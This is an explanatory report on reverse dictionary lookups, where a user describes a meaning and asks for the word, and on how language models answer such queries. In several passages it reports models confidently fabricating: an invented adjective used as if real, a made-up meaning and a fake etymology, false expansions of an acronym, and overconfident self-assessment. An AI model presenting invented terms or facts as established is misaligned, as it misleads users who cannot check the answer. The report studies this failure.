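# When users describe a meaning and ask for the word: fabricated terms in language model answers

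## What is a reverse lookup, and what counts as making up an answer?

A reverse lookup starts from a meaning and searches for the word. For example, someone describes the small plastic tip of a shoelace, asks what it is called, and learns that the word is "aglet". People have long used thesauruses and printed reverse dictionaries for such searches, and they now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model may reply with the right word, a real word that means something else, or a word that nobody uses. Someone who doesn't already know the word has little basis for telling these replies apart. It is an open question whether models make up more answers, and do so more confidently, when asked for a term than when asked to define one.

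In a *forward query*, the user gives a term and asks what it means. In a *reverse query*, the user gives a meaning and asks for the term. The *target* is the term the user wants, if there is one. Researchers who test models on reverse queries call this the reverse-dictionary task, which *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) describes as mapping a description to a word.

### Two directions between words and meanings

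Linguists have older names for the two directions of lookup. Semasiology goes from a word to its meanings, and onomasiology goes from a concept to its names. "What do you call long, thin pieces of deep-fried potato?" is an onomasiological question, which an American will answer with "french fries" and a Briton with "chips". "What does 'chips' mean?" is a semasiological question. In Britain the word means those same pieces of fried potato, but in the United States it means thin, crisp slices. Looking up the word for a food in British English and then looking up that word's meaning in American English can therefore lead to a different food.

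The linguist Lehmann describes the links between expressions and meanings as many-to-many. In a conversation, he says, the speaker starts from a meaning and looks for an expression, while the hearer starts from an expression and looks for its meaning. A thesaurus helps the speaker, and a bilingual dictionary has a half for each role. *Semasiology and Onomasiology*, a study of 471 uses of the English preposition "over", ranks the distinction between these two directions among the most basic in linguistics, but also argues that close analysis of usage cannot keep them strictly apart. They are easy enough to tell apart in a single question to a chatbot, since the user has typed either a term or a description.

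### Five situations behind a reverse query

Someone asking for a word usually cannot tell how many words fit the meaning. There may be exactly one, as with the tip of a shoelace. Merriam-Webster defines "aglet" as the tag that covers the end of a lace, and OneLook, a dictionary search engine, finds 24 dictionaries with an entry for it. In this case, saying that English has no such word is as much an error as giving a wrong word.

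A description may also fit several near-synonyms. For a person who talks a great deal, English has "talkative", "loquacious", "garrulous" and "voluble", and Merriam-Webster distinguishes their shades of meaning. "Loquacious" suggests fluency and "voluble" an easy, unending flow, while "garrulous" implies that the talk is tedious. All four match the description, so the word the asker wants depends on how they feel about the talker, which the description may well leave out.

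Sometimes English uses a phrase for a meaning, and the single word for it is foreign or rare. German speakers say *übermorgen* for the day after tomorrow. English once had "overmorrow". Wiktionary's *overmorrow* entry marks the word as archaic and traces it to Myles Coverdale's Bible of 1535, as a piece-by-piece copy of the German word. Dictionary.com's *Word of the Day* dates its use to a few decades in the sixteenth century, yet quotes an 1880 translation of Goethe's *Faust* that uses it. "Overmorrow" is a true answer if the reply adds that hardly anyone has used it for centuries. Without that warning, it will mislead someone who wants a word for an email.

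Some meanings have no established single word in a given language. These are called *lexical gaps*. English has "orphan", "widow" and "widower" but no counterpart for a parent whose child has died. In *What To Call a Parent Who Loses a Child*, a transcript from the language radio show A Way with Words, a teacher from Michigan who had lost her only son asks the hosts for such a word. They tell her that English does not have one, but offer the phrase "bereaved mother" and mention a Hebrew word. They also bring up "daddow", a blend of "dad" and "widow" that they find too flippant, and "vilomah", which they say "hasn't really caught on".

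Karla Holloway, a professor of English at Duke University who had lost a son, proposed "vilomah" in May 2009 as a name for a parent whose child has died. In *A Name For A Parent Whose Child Has Died*, Holloway (2009) says she considered borrowing from Swahili, Greek, French or Thai, or making up a word herself, before she settled on a Sanskrit word that she glossed as "against a natural order". In *A Memorial Day for Parents Whose Children Have Died*, Holloway (2022) wrote that she had "offered" the word as a name. *In Sanskrit*, on her website, lists users of the word, including foundations in Vermont and the United Kingdom and a football club for bereaved fathers in Chelmsford. The word is in real use, but mostly by groups of bereaved parents, and this does not make it a word that English speakers in general would recognise. Gaps in vocabulary also differ between languages. Chinese has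 *shīdú* for parents who lose an only child, a word that probably arose around 2000, according to *A word for parents who lose an only child*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

Finally, the description may be at fault. Suppose someone asks for "the metal ring at the end of a shoelace". The newsletter *A.Word.A.Day* defines an aglet as a tag or metal sheath on the end of a lace that helps it through the eyelet holes. "The end of a shoelace" fits an aglet, but "metal ring" fits the rim of an eyelet, and no part of a shoe fits both. A careful reply gives both words or asks which part the person means. Other descriptions are accurate but too vague. For example, "a word for a feeling about the past" could be nostalgia, regret or a dozen others.

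### Kinds of wrong answer

*Fabrication* here means presenting a term, or a meaning of a term, as established when it is not. A model answering a reverse query can fabricate by giving either an *invented term*, which is a word or phrase that is not in use, or a *misapplied term*, which is a real word presented with a meaning it does not have.

Rips (2026), in *"Actorive"??*, a guest post on Language Log, reports a term invented by a language model. During a discussion of linguistics, the model repeatedly used the adjective "actorive" in technical prose, with no sign that the word was new. Rips could not find it in the Oxford English Dictionary or through Google. When he asked whether it was a real word, the model answered "No — not really" and proposed established alternatives such as "agentive". Rips had not asked for a term, so this is not strictly a reverse query, but the model still gave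 a concept a made-up name. Google's AI also fabricated a meaning for the word, suggesting that it might be an "archaic or reconstructed variant" from early phonetic research. A cautious person who used Google to check the word could therefore have found a false explanation of it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives an example of a misapplied term. A riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. The answer is a coffee bean. A model without step-by-step reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified this line by line, saying that a sugar cube is white but appears dark in coffee. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil and a candle before answering correctly. Misapplied terms are harder to catch than invented ones because a quick search confirms that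 the word exists. To catch the error, the asker has to compare the word's definition with the original description.

In a third kind of error, the answer gives an existing term a false etymology, author or date. The term may be the one the asker wanted, so a test that checks only the word will miss the error. People make such mistakes too. Holloway's 2009 essay calls "widow" a Sanskrit word, but the hosts of A Way with Words point out that it came from Old English and has only a distant connection to Sanskrit. After Holloway proposed "vilomah", The Christian Century reports, scholars pointed out that the Sanskrit word does not connote the death of a child. Yet the summary on the radio show's web page lists "vilomah" as the Sanskrit word for a bereaved parent, although the hosts had described it more carefully on air. A model that learned from such pages could repeat the claim without inventing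 anything. The answer would still be wrong, and the classes used here depend on what an answer asserts, whatever the source of the error.

Language models also make up answers to forward queries. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another the name of an investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot responded that it didn't know.

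A *labelled coinage*, a new word openly offered as new, is not a fabrication, because it is not presented as a word people already use. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) gave models a definition and asked for slang words that do not exist in the conventional English lexicon. This resembles a reverse query, except that the request rules out established words. In *We Had ChatGPT Coin Nonsense Phrases*, Dictionary.com's editors had the chatbot produce word pairs that supposedly appear nowhere in print, then wrote definitions for their favourites. Literary Hub's *This AI-generated dictionary is very cool and also terrifying* describes a dictionary called This Word Does Not Exist, a name that labels its entries as invented.

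The same term can therefore be honest in one sentence and a fabrication in another. "You could call such a parent a vilomah, a name that Karla Holloway proposed in 2009" is true, but "The English word for such a parent is 'vilomah'" wrongly presents the coinage as an established word. To decide whether a coinage has since become established, lexicographers look for *attestation*, evidence that people have used the word with the given meaning, and they have working rules for how much they need. An answer that labels a word as new can still contain other fabrications. A reader of Rips's post recalled asking ChatGPT for new words and receiving a fake etymology for "smile" in support of one of them.

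### What a model does when it answers

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probability of a word made of several tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step. For example, if a model gave "ag" a hypothetical probability of 0.6 after "the tip of a shoelace is an", and then gave "let" 0.95, "aglet" would have a probability of 0.57.

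The model doesn't look words up in a list at any step of this procedure. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, contrasts predicting plausible continuations with retrieving verified facts. English has "agentive" and "causative", so "-ive" is a likely ending for an adjective of that sort, and the model can produce "actorive", which is correctly spelled and easy to understand but isn't in any dictionary. Some chatbots can search the web before they reply, but the model still predicts its answer in the same way, using the search results as additional text.

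The probabilities come from training in two broad stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts them better. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. In one common method, people rank the model's outputs, and developers train a separate reward model on the rankings. As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains, the reward model gives any text a single score for how much people would like it, and the language model learns to produce text that scores higher. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly.

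### Abstention, calibration and the two halves of the question

*Abstention* means declining to give an answer, or saying that the answer is unknown or does not exist. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests that includes unanswerable questions, counts "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a problem in the question. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on 62,411 concepts that do not exist, also counts requests for more context. In a reverse lookup, a model can abstain by saying "I don't know the word", which describes a limit of the model, or "English has no single word for this", which is a claim about English. That claim is correct for the bereaved parent but false for the shoelace tip.

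*Calibration* is the match between how confident answers are and how often they are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses weather forecasting as an example. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was very poorly calibrated when they had it pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and stating 0.103 every time would have scored about 0.09. The gap between stated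 chance and success rate is probably wider than it would be on a list that someone else drew up, because the model chose the problems it rated itself most likely to settle.

A model can misjudge what it knows in either direction. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an *illusion*, where a model indicates that it can answer and is wrong, from an *omission*, where it indicates that it cannot although its answer would be correct. On a reverse query, an illusion can put "actorive" into someone's essay, while an omission leaves a user without "aglet" even though the model could have supplied it. The direction of the error seems to depend on difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on easy ones. *Large Language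 Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models tuned to follow instructions are less well calibrated than their base versions, and that they give an answer of their own up to 26% more confidence than the identical answer from a user.

How often models fabricate and how confidently they do it are separate measurements. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On a hundred reverse queries, one model might invent ten terms and state each of them flatly, while another invents twenty but warns for most of them that the word may not exist. A hedged answer of this kind still counts as a fabrication, at low confidence, because it presents the word as one that people use. The fabrication rate also depends on whether abstentions are counted. A model that abstains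 on sixty queries out of a hundred and fabricates on ten has a rate of 10% of all queries but 25% of the answers it gave.

A fair comparison of the two directions would test the same models on the same word-and-meaning pairs, asking for the meaning in one test and the word in the other. It would also match each meaning that has no term with a term that has no meaning. No published study appears to have done this. The available evidence comes from tests that run in only one direction and from related tasks whose relevance has to be inferred.

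## How well do models find a word from its description?

A reverse dictionary test gives a system descriptions of words and checks whether it returns the right word for each. Researchers have built systems for this task since at least the early 2000s, and the newest ones return the right word far more often than the old ones did. However, a language model can also answer with a word that isn't on any list, an error the old systems couldn't make because they chose from a fixed list of words.

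### Searching a fixed list of words

The earliest systems compared the user's description with dictionary definitions and returned the word whose definition looked most similar. In *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary* (2015), Hill, Cho and colleagues instead compared vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings.

A program called Word2Vec gave each word a vector of 500 numbers based on about 8 billion words of running text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A second network was then trained to turn a whole definition into a vector of the same length. For example, training pushed the vector for "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa" towards the vector for "giraffe". The training data contained about 900,000 such pairs covering 100,000 words, taken from five dictionaries and the opening paragraphs of Simple Wikipedia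 articles.

To answer a query, the system turns the description into a vector, compares it with the vector of every word on its list, and ranks the words from closest to farthest. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with the description at (0.6, 0.8) and "giraffe" at (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. "Antelope" at (0, 1) would score 0.8 and "valve" at (0.8, −0.6) would score 0, so the user would see the three words in that order.

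A system like this can't invent a term, because every answer comes from its list. It also always returns an answer, because some word on the list is nearest to any description. English has no single word for a parent whose child has died, but that description would still produce a ranking, perhaps with "orphan" or "widow" near the top.

Hill and colleagues built three test sets. The *seen* set had 500 definitions from the training data, and the *unseen* set had 500 words whose definitions they had kept out of training. Both came from WordNet, a large database of English words. The third set had 200 fairly common words that ten native speakers described in a sentence each, such as "when you like one thing more than another thing" for "prefer". To remove descriptions that people could not solve, two other people listed up to three words that fitted each description, and the writer had to try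 again if the target was on neither list.

Accuracy@10 is the share of queries for which the target word is among the top ten results, and the median rank is the target's middle position across all queries, counting the top place as 0. On the seen set, OneLook's reverse dictionary had a median rank of 0 and an accuracy@10 of 89%, but its database already contained those definitions. On the human-written descriptions, its median rank was 18.5 and its accuracy@10 was 38%. One of the networks also reached 38%, and it ranked the target in the top hundred for 66% of descriptions, compared with 58% for OneLook.

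With a tool like that, the user has to read through dozens of candidates to find the right word. This suits someone who has the word on the tip of their tongue but is much less useful to someone who has never seen it.

Dictionary.com also had a reverse dictionary at the time, but Hill and colleagues left it out of the detailed comparison because it returned no candidates for over 96% of the definitions. That was reasonable, since every definition in the test had a matching word and an empty result was always a failure. For the same reason, the test couldn't show whether any of these systems would correctly return nothing when no word matched.

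### Prompting a language model for the word

Large language models don't need a word list or special training to find a word from its description. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 15 open models. The prompt showed a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The model then continued the text. Given "a small very thin pancake", it should produce "crepe". An answer counted only if it exactly matched the expected word or a listed synonym. Most items came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete, nameable objects.

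Accuracy rose notably with just three example pairs and levelled off at around 12 to 24. On the 200 human-written descriptions from Hill and colleagues, LLaMA2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, gave the right word for 74%. RoBERTa, an older model that other researchers had trained specifically as a reverse dictionary, managed 43%. Both figures count only a single answer, which is a much stricter test than whether the right word appears in the top ten.

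Xu and colleagues also ran control conditions to see what the examples contributed. In one, they gave no examples and asked the model to continue a sentence of the form "... can be called as". Average accuracy was 25.2% lower than with 24 examples. In another, they paired the example descriptions with the wrong words. They also shuffled the words across the whole dataset and scored the models on producing the randomly assigned word, so knowledge of English could not help.

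The condition without examples is closest to what a chatbot user types, but its results probably understate what a chatbot can do. The models were base models, without post-training, and a base model may fail an exact-match test because it keeps writing after the right word. On a different task in the same study, answers to plain-language prompts were often wordy, and the arrow format made them more precise.

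In a follow-up, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the larger LLaMA3-70B's accuracy rose from 79.51% with one example to 89.45% with 24. They also tried to mislead the model with an example that matched the query's description exactly but replaced the right answer with a capital letter, a random string or an unrelated word. When this was the only example, the model copied the false label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the real word. So a model can produce a nonsense name for something it is able to name if the prompt already contains that name.

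Words for concrete objects are probably easier to find. A good description of a crepe leaves little doubt about the word, while a description of a mood or a type of argument may fit several. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 study that their results might not carry over to other kinds of words, and that a practical reverse dictionary would need testing on a wider range.

In a newer test, described in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 entries from an ordinary English dictionary and asked 12 open models for the word that matched each definition, with no examples in the prompt. Accuracy averaged 58.77%, ranging from 43.24% for Gemma-3 4B to 82.50% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The scoring compared strings of letters, so a good synonym counted as an error. The share of answers that would satisfy a user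 is therefore likely somewhat higher.

The study included English entries only for comparison. Its main subject was the dialect of Mainz, Germany, in which sparkling mineral water is "Bitzelwasser" and hunger is "Schimmes". Bui and colleagues gave the models 1,851 meanings in Standard German and asked for the dialect word. The average accuracy was 0.56%, and even GPT-OSS 120B reached only 1.51%. Some of the misses may be spelling variants, since speakers spell even the dialect's name in two ways, "Meenzerisch" and "Määnzerisch". Examples and spelling rules didn't help much. Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 1.03% to 1.24% with five examples in the prompt and fell to 0.76% with rules that another model had extracted from the training data, but neither change was statistically significant.

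Fabrication matters most in situations much like this one, where the models hardly knew any of the words. The prompt asked for a single dialect term with no commentary, which left no room to say "I don't know". Even the best model gave about 1,820 answers that didn't match. Some were presumably words from Standard German or neighbouring dialects, and others may not exist anywhere. Bui and colleagues counted them all as wrong, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how many words the models made up.

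Size makes a large difference among small models. Cárdenas Piepereit gave three of them descriptions of 200 objects. The smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, correctly named 30, while SmolLM2-1.7B named 148 and Phi-3-mini 138. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are far larger than any of these and would probably do better on common English words than the open models that Bui and colleagues tested. It's harder to guess how they would do on the Mainz dialect, since people rarely write dialects down.

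### Turning candidates back into dictionary words

A system can also use a language model's answers to search a fixed list of words. *GEAR* (Almeman and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) does this in four steps: generate, embed, average and rank. GPT-4o-mini first generates a list of candidate words for a given definition. A second model then turns each candidate into a vector (embeds it). The system averages these vectors and ranks all the terms in the dictionary by how close they are to the average.

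Averaging the candidates' vectors makes the method less dependent on any one candidate. If the model proposes "aglet", "lace tip" and "ferrule" for the end of a shoelace, the dictionary entry nearest to their average may well be "aglet", even if the model didn't put it first.

Almeman and Espinosa-Anke tested GEAR on the three sets from Hill and colleagues, using three versions of the prompt. GEAR ranked the target word first for 89% to 93% of the human-written descriptions, compared with 43% for the best earlier system. On the unseen definitions, it did so for 65% to 70%, compared with 20% for the best earlier system. On a broader collection of dictionaries, from WordNet to Urban Dictionary, searching by vectors alone did far worse on average than asking the language model alone, although it was competitive for highly technical dictionaries. Adding the vectors to the language model's candidates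 improved the results.

The scores on the older sets are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini may well have trained on both WordNet and the test sets. Hill and colleagues kept the unseen definitions away from their own networks, but WordNet is free to download and they put their test sets online. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this suspicion, since GEAR did about as well on the unseen set as on the seen one. By contrast, one older system ranked 92% of the seen words first but only 3% of the unseen ones, as one would expect if it had memorised its training data. The 93% also comes from everyday words with descriptions that other people had already solved, so it can't be assumed to hold for obscure technical terms.

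GEAR can't give the user an invented term, because its output always comes from the dictionary, but its candidates can include one. If GPT-4o-mini proposed "actorive" alongside "agentive" and "causative", the second model would turn all three into vectors, and "actorive" would affect the average. The user would see only real words, with no sign that one of the candidates was made up. GEAR would also return a full list of real words for a description of something that has no name, as would the system that Hill and colleagues built.

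### Films, cheeses and clouds

People also forget the names of particular things. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a track for such cases. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 622 queries about 53 types of things. Each system had to search about 6.4 million Wikipedia articles and return up to 1,000, ranking the right one as high as possible. Many of the targets are films or celebrities, whose names are not dictionary words. Others, such as a type of cloud (*cirrostratus fibratus*) or a cheese (Metton), are much closer to the targets of a reverse dictionary query.

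Users of a film forum wrote 172 of the queries. NIST assessors wrote another 150. They looked at pictures of films, celebrities and landmarks, and wrote a query whenever they recognised something but couldn't name it. Language models wrote the other 300 from summaries of Wikipedia articles. The models were told to sound unsure and could add one or two plausible but wrong details.

All this makes the queries messier than dictionary definitions. One assessor, trying to name Jerry O'Connell, remembered him from television commercials "for casinos maybe" and was "pretty sure" a talk show he appeared on was not the one with Whoopi Goldberg. Keyword search handles such hedges badly. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks the actor in a film was Tom Hanks when it was really Bill Paxton.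 A standard keyword search gives "Tom Hanks" as much weight as it would if the user were certain.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had small language models rewrite each query as a list of keywords before the search. This raised the share of targets found by 20.61% and a score for the top ten results by 33.88%. They instructed the models to drop phrases like "I think it was" and most other signs of doubt. That helps the search, but a chatbot given only the rewritten query would lack information about which details the user was unsure of.

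A system scores higher on the track when it puts the right article higher in its list. The *reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the target's position, so it is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, or 0 if the target is missing. The track's official measure is NDCG@1000, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first 1,000 results. When there is only one right answer, it equals 1/log₂(position + 1), which falls more slowly than the reciprocal rank. Second place scores 0.63, third 0.5 and thousandth 0.1.

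Suppose a system is given three descriptions. It ranks the target word "giraffe" first for one, ranks the target "aglet" third for another, after "eyelet" and "grommet", and leaves the target out of its results for the last. Its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 0.44, and its mean NDCG is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.50.

These are four of the 32 runs that groups submitted:

| Run | Mean reciprocal rank | Target found | NDCG@1000 |
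|---|---|---|---|
| Best run (scrb-tot-04) | 0.63 | 91% | 0.68 |
| Merged search results, reordered by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 66% | 0.41 |
| Titles proposed by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 35% | 0.30 |
| Keyword search (PyTerrier baseline) | 0.11 | 49% | 0.17 |

The run that used titles from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, is the most like asking a chatbot. Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026), in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, gave the model each query and asked for up to 20 titles of Wikipedia articles that might match. The right article was in the list for 35% of queries, usually near the top. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.28 across all queries, or about 0.8 across the successful ones (0.28 divided by 0.35). These figures imply that the model's first title was right for between 21% and 28% of all queries. Keyword search found more of the targets, but it could list 1,000 articles per query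 and tended to rank the targets far down.

Even 35% may be too high an estimate of the model's ability, because other language models wrote nearly half of the queries. On two earlier sets of real forum posts about films, the same method found only 14% and 17% of the targets. On a set from the 2024 track that included machine-written queries, it found 63%. The forum users may have asked about more obscure films, which could explain part of the difference. The model's training data may also have included some of the test queries. The official description of the run, TREC's *gemini-retrieval* (2025), states that the group could not be fully confident that no data from the film forum had gone into the run.

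### What happens to an invented title

Before Gemini's titles were scored, Zhou and colleagues checked whether each one exactly matched the title of a Wikipedia article. If it didn't, they tried alternative names and redirects, which are links that send a reader from one title to another. If that failed too, they removed any words in brackets, such as "(film)", and tried again. A title that still matched nothing could not appear in the results.

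Matching answers to a catalogue is a useful safeguard for a search tool. If the model makes up a film called *The Runaway Mule*, the user never sees it. But the check only confirms that an article exists and doesn't compare it with the description, so a real film with a completely different plot still gets through. The check therefore removes the film equivalent of invented terms but leaves the equivalent of misapplied ones.

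Checking answers against a catalogue can even turn a made-up answer into a real but wrong one. The settings that TREC lists for the run include a minimum score for a keyword search on names, which suggests that a title could count even if it was only similar to a real one. A made-up title might then have entered the list as the real title it resembled. The check can also throw out a correct answer if the catalogue doesn't have it. That couldn't happen in the TREC test, because the organisers made sure that every target was in the collection, but it could happen if last year's slang were checked against an older dictionary.

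Matching also hides how often the model invented titles. The published scores don't distinguish a query that returned 20 real but wrong titles from one that returned 20 invented titles. Zhou and colleagues must have had this information at some point, since their program had to look up every title. The number of titles that failed to match would have been a rough upper limit on the number invented.

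### Scores that never reward silence

Every query in these tests has an answer, and the people who built them took care to ensure this. For *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 573 questions about half-remembered things and had a second person search for each answer. They dropped a question if that person reached a different answer and didn't accept the original one after seeing it explained. People scored 98% on the remaining questions and the best AI system scored 56%, although this selection partly explains the human score.

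Removing ambiguous questions makes the scoring fair, but it also removes questions for which a good answer would be "it could be either of these". One of the remaining questions showed a photo of a building in Ibadan, Nigeria, and asked for the bank opposite it. ChatGPT-4o named a First Bank branch and gave its full street address, but the right answer was a Zenith Bank branch. The instructions had asked for a short string as the final answer, and the scoring recorded only that this one was wrong.

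A ranked list also doesn't show how certain the system is. The top word may be an excellent match or only the least bad of several poor ones. Cosine similarities could give some indication, and Zhou and colleagues did ask Gemini to rate the relevance of each title from 1 to 5. But the TREC measures depend only on position, so a system that rated its wrong titles 5 would score the same as one that rated them 1, if both ranked the titles in the same order.

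With these measures, a guess can't lower the score. If the target is missing from a list, adding another title at the bottom raises the score if it is the target and leaves it at 0 if not. The same is true of exact-match tests. Suppose two models can each produce the right word for 60 out of 100 descriptions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses, gets 5 of them right, and scores 65%, but it has also given 35 wrong answers, some of which may be words that don't exist.

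One test does track made-up answers. In *FFE-Hallu*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models the meanings of 200 Persian idioms and proverbs and asked for the expressions. They sorted the answers into correct expressions, real expressions with a different meaning, and expressions that don't exist in Persian, a group that also included plain literal phrases. The last two categories nearly match the distinction between misapplied and invented terms. But all 200 meanings have a real expression, and there is no category for answers in which the model says it doesn't know.

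## Are models worse at naming a thing than at describing it?

Reverse dictionary tests give a model a description and ask for the word, so they can't show whether a model that misses "aglet" could have defined it. Other studies ask models about the same fact in both directions. Models often do much better in one direction than the other, but naming isn't always harder. The order in which the training text presented the fact seems to matter more than whether the answer is a name.

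### Facts learned in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up facts about imaginary celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these facts, which means that they trained the existing model further on a small set of new text. For 30 celebrities, the name came before the description in every training sentence. For another 30, the description came first. They then asked about each celebrity in both directions, using new wording, and counted exact matches:

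| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The top row looks like a problem with names. The model gave the right description for half of the names, but it never produced a name from a description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The bottom row shows the opposite, with the model producing nearly every name from its description but hardly ever describing anyone correctly from the name.

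GPT-3 reversed a fact almost perfectly when the prompt contained it, so it could make the inference. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from how the model learns. Training on "A is B" makes the model better at predicting B after seeing A, but doesn't require it to predict A after seeing B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the failure partly to the training objective.

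Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Models that learned only by predicting the next word scored close to 0% on reversed facts. The researchers then put a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, sometimes had to predict a name after seeing the description. Its accuracy on reversed facts about imaginary celebrities rose to 45.0%. When the blanks never covered the names, accuracy was 0%.

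A model should therefore find a word more easily if its training text often put the description first, as in "the plastic tip of a shoelace is called an aglet". Common words presumably occur many times in both orders, but a rare word may appear mostly in dictionaries and glossaries, which put the word first.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named the right parent 79% of the time when asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. They then asked for the child in each of the 1,573 pairs this produced, and GPT-4 was right for only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. Both questions ask for a name, so a general difficulty with names can't explain the difference. Text about the family probably starts with the famous son far more often than with his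 mother.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, however, that "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B". A crepe is a pancake, but "crepe" is a poor answer to "What do you call a pancake?" A fair test of the two directions needs descriptions that fit only one word, such as "a small very thin pancake".

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

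A model can get a question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but doesn't produce it when asked. The second kind of error is a *recall failure*. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two using WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and tests 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Each fact connects two things that a Wikipedia article mentions one after the other. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money mentions the band first and its bassist, Bobby Paterson, later. A *direct* question asks for the thing mentioned later, here the bassist. A *reverse* question gives the bassist and asks for the band.

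To test storage, Calderon and colleagues gave the model the article's text up to just before "Bobby Paterson" and had it continue. A second item gave the same passage followed by a question. The model answered each item eight times, and they counted a fact as stored if more than half of its gradable answers to either item were right. They turned off step-by-step reasoning, or "thinking", for these tests, because a model might otherwise work out a fact it hadn't stored.

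To test recall, they removed the passage and asked two direct and two reverse questions in different wording. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it passed all four. When they compared directions, they counted it as knowing the fact in one direction only if it passed both questions in that direction.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse.

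The gap disappeared when the models could choose from four answers. Nine of the 13 then did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. If GPT-5 had stored nothing connecting Bobby Paterson with Love and Money, seeing the band's name next to three others shouldn't have helped it much. The results therefore suggest that the model had the information but couldn't produce the name unaided.

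Thinking had a similar effect. It raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Thinking doesn't add facts to a model's memory, but a model could use it to infer an answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues checked for such inference by comparing stored facts with ones that had failed the storage test. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the model had failed to recall, but no more than 20% of those that had failed the test. The small Gemma 3 models were only prompted to reason, and this made their correct answers less consistent.

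The storage tests have the same answers as the direct questions, so restricting the comparison to stored facts might have favoured the direct questions. But Calderon and colleagues still found reverse questions substantially harder when they included all the facts, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

The recall problem was even larger for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. People probably use a reverse lookup most often for words they seldom meet. If the same pattern holds for vocabulary, a model may well have stored such a word and still fail to produce it.

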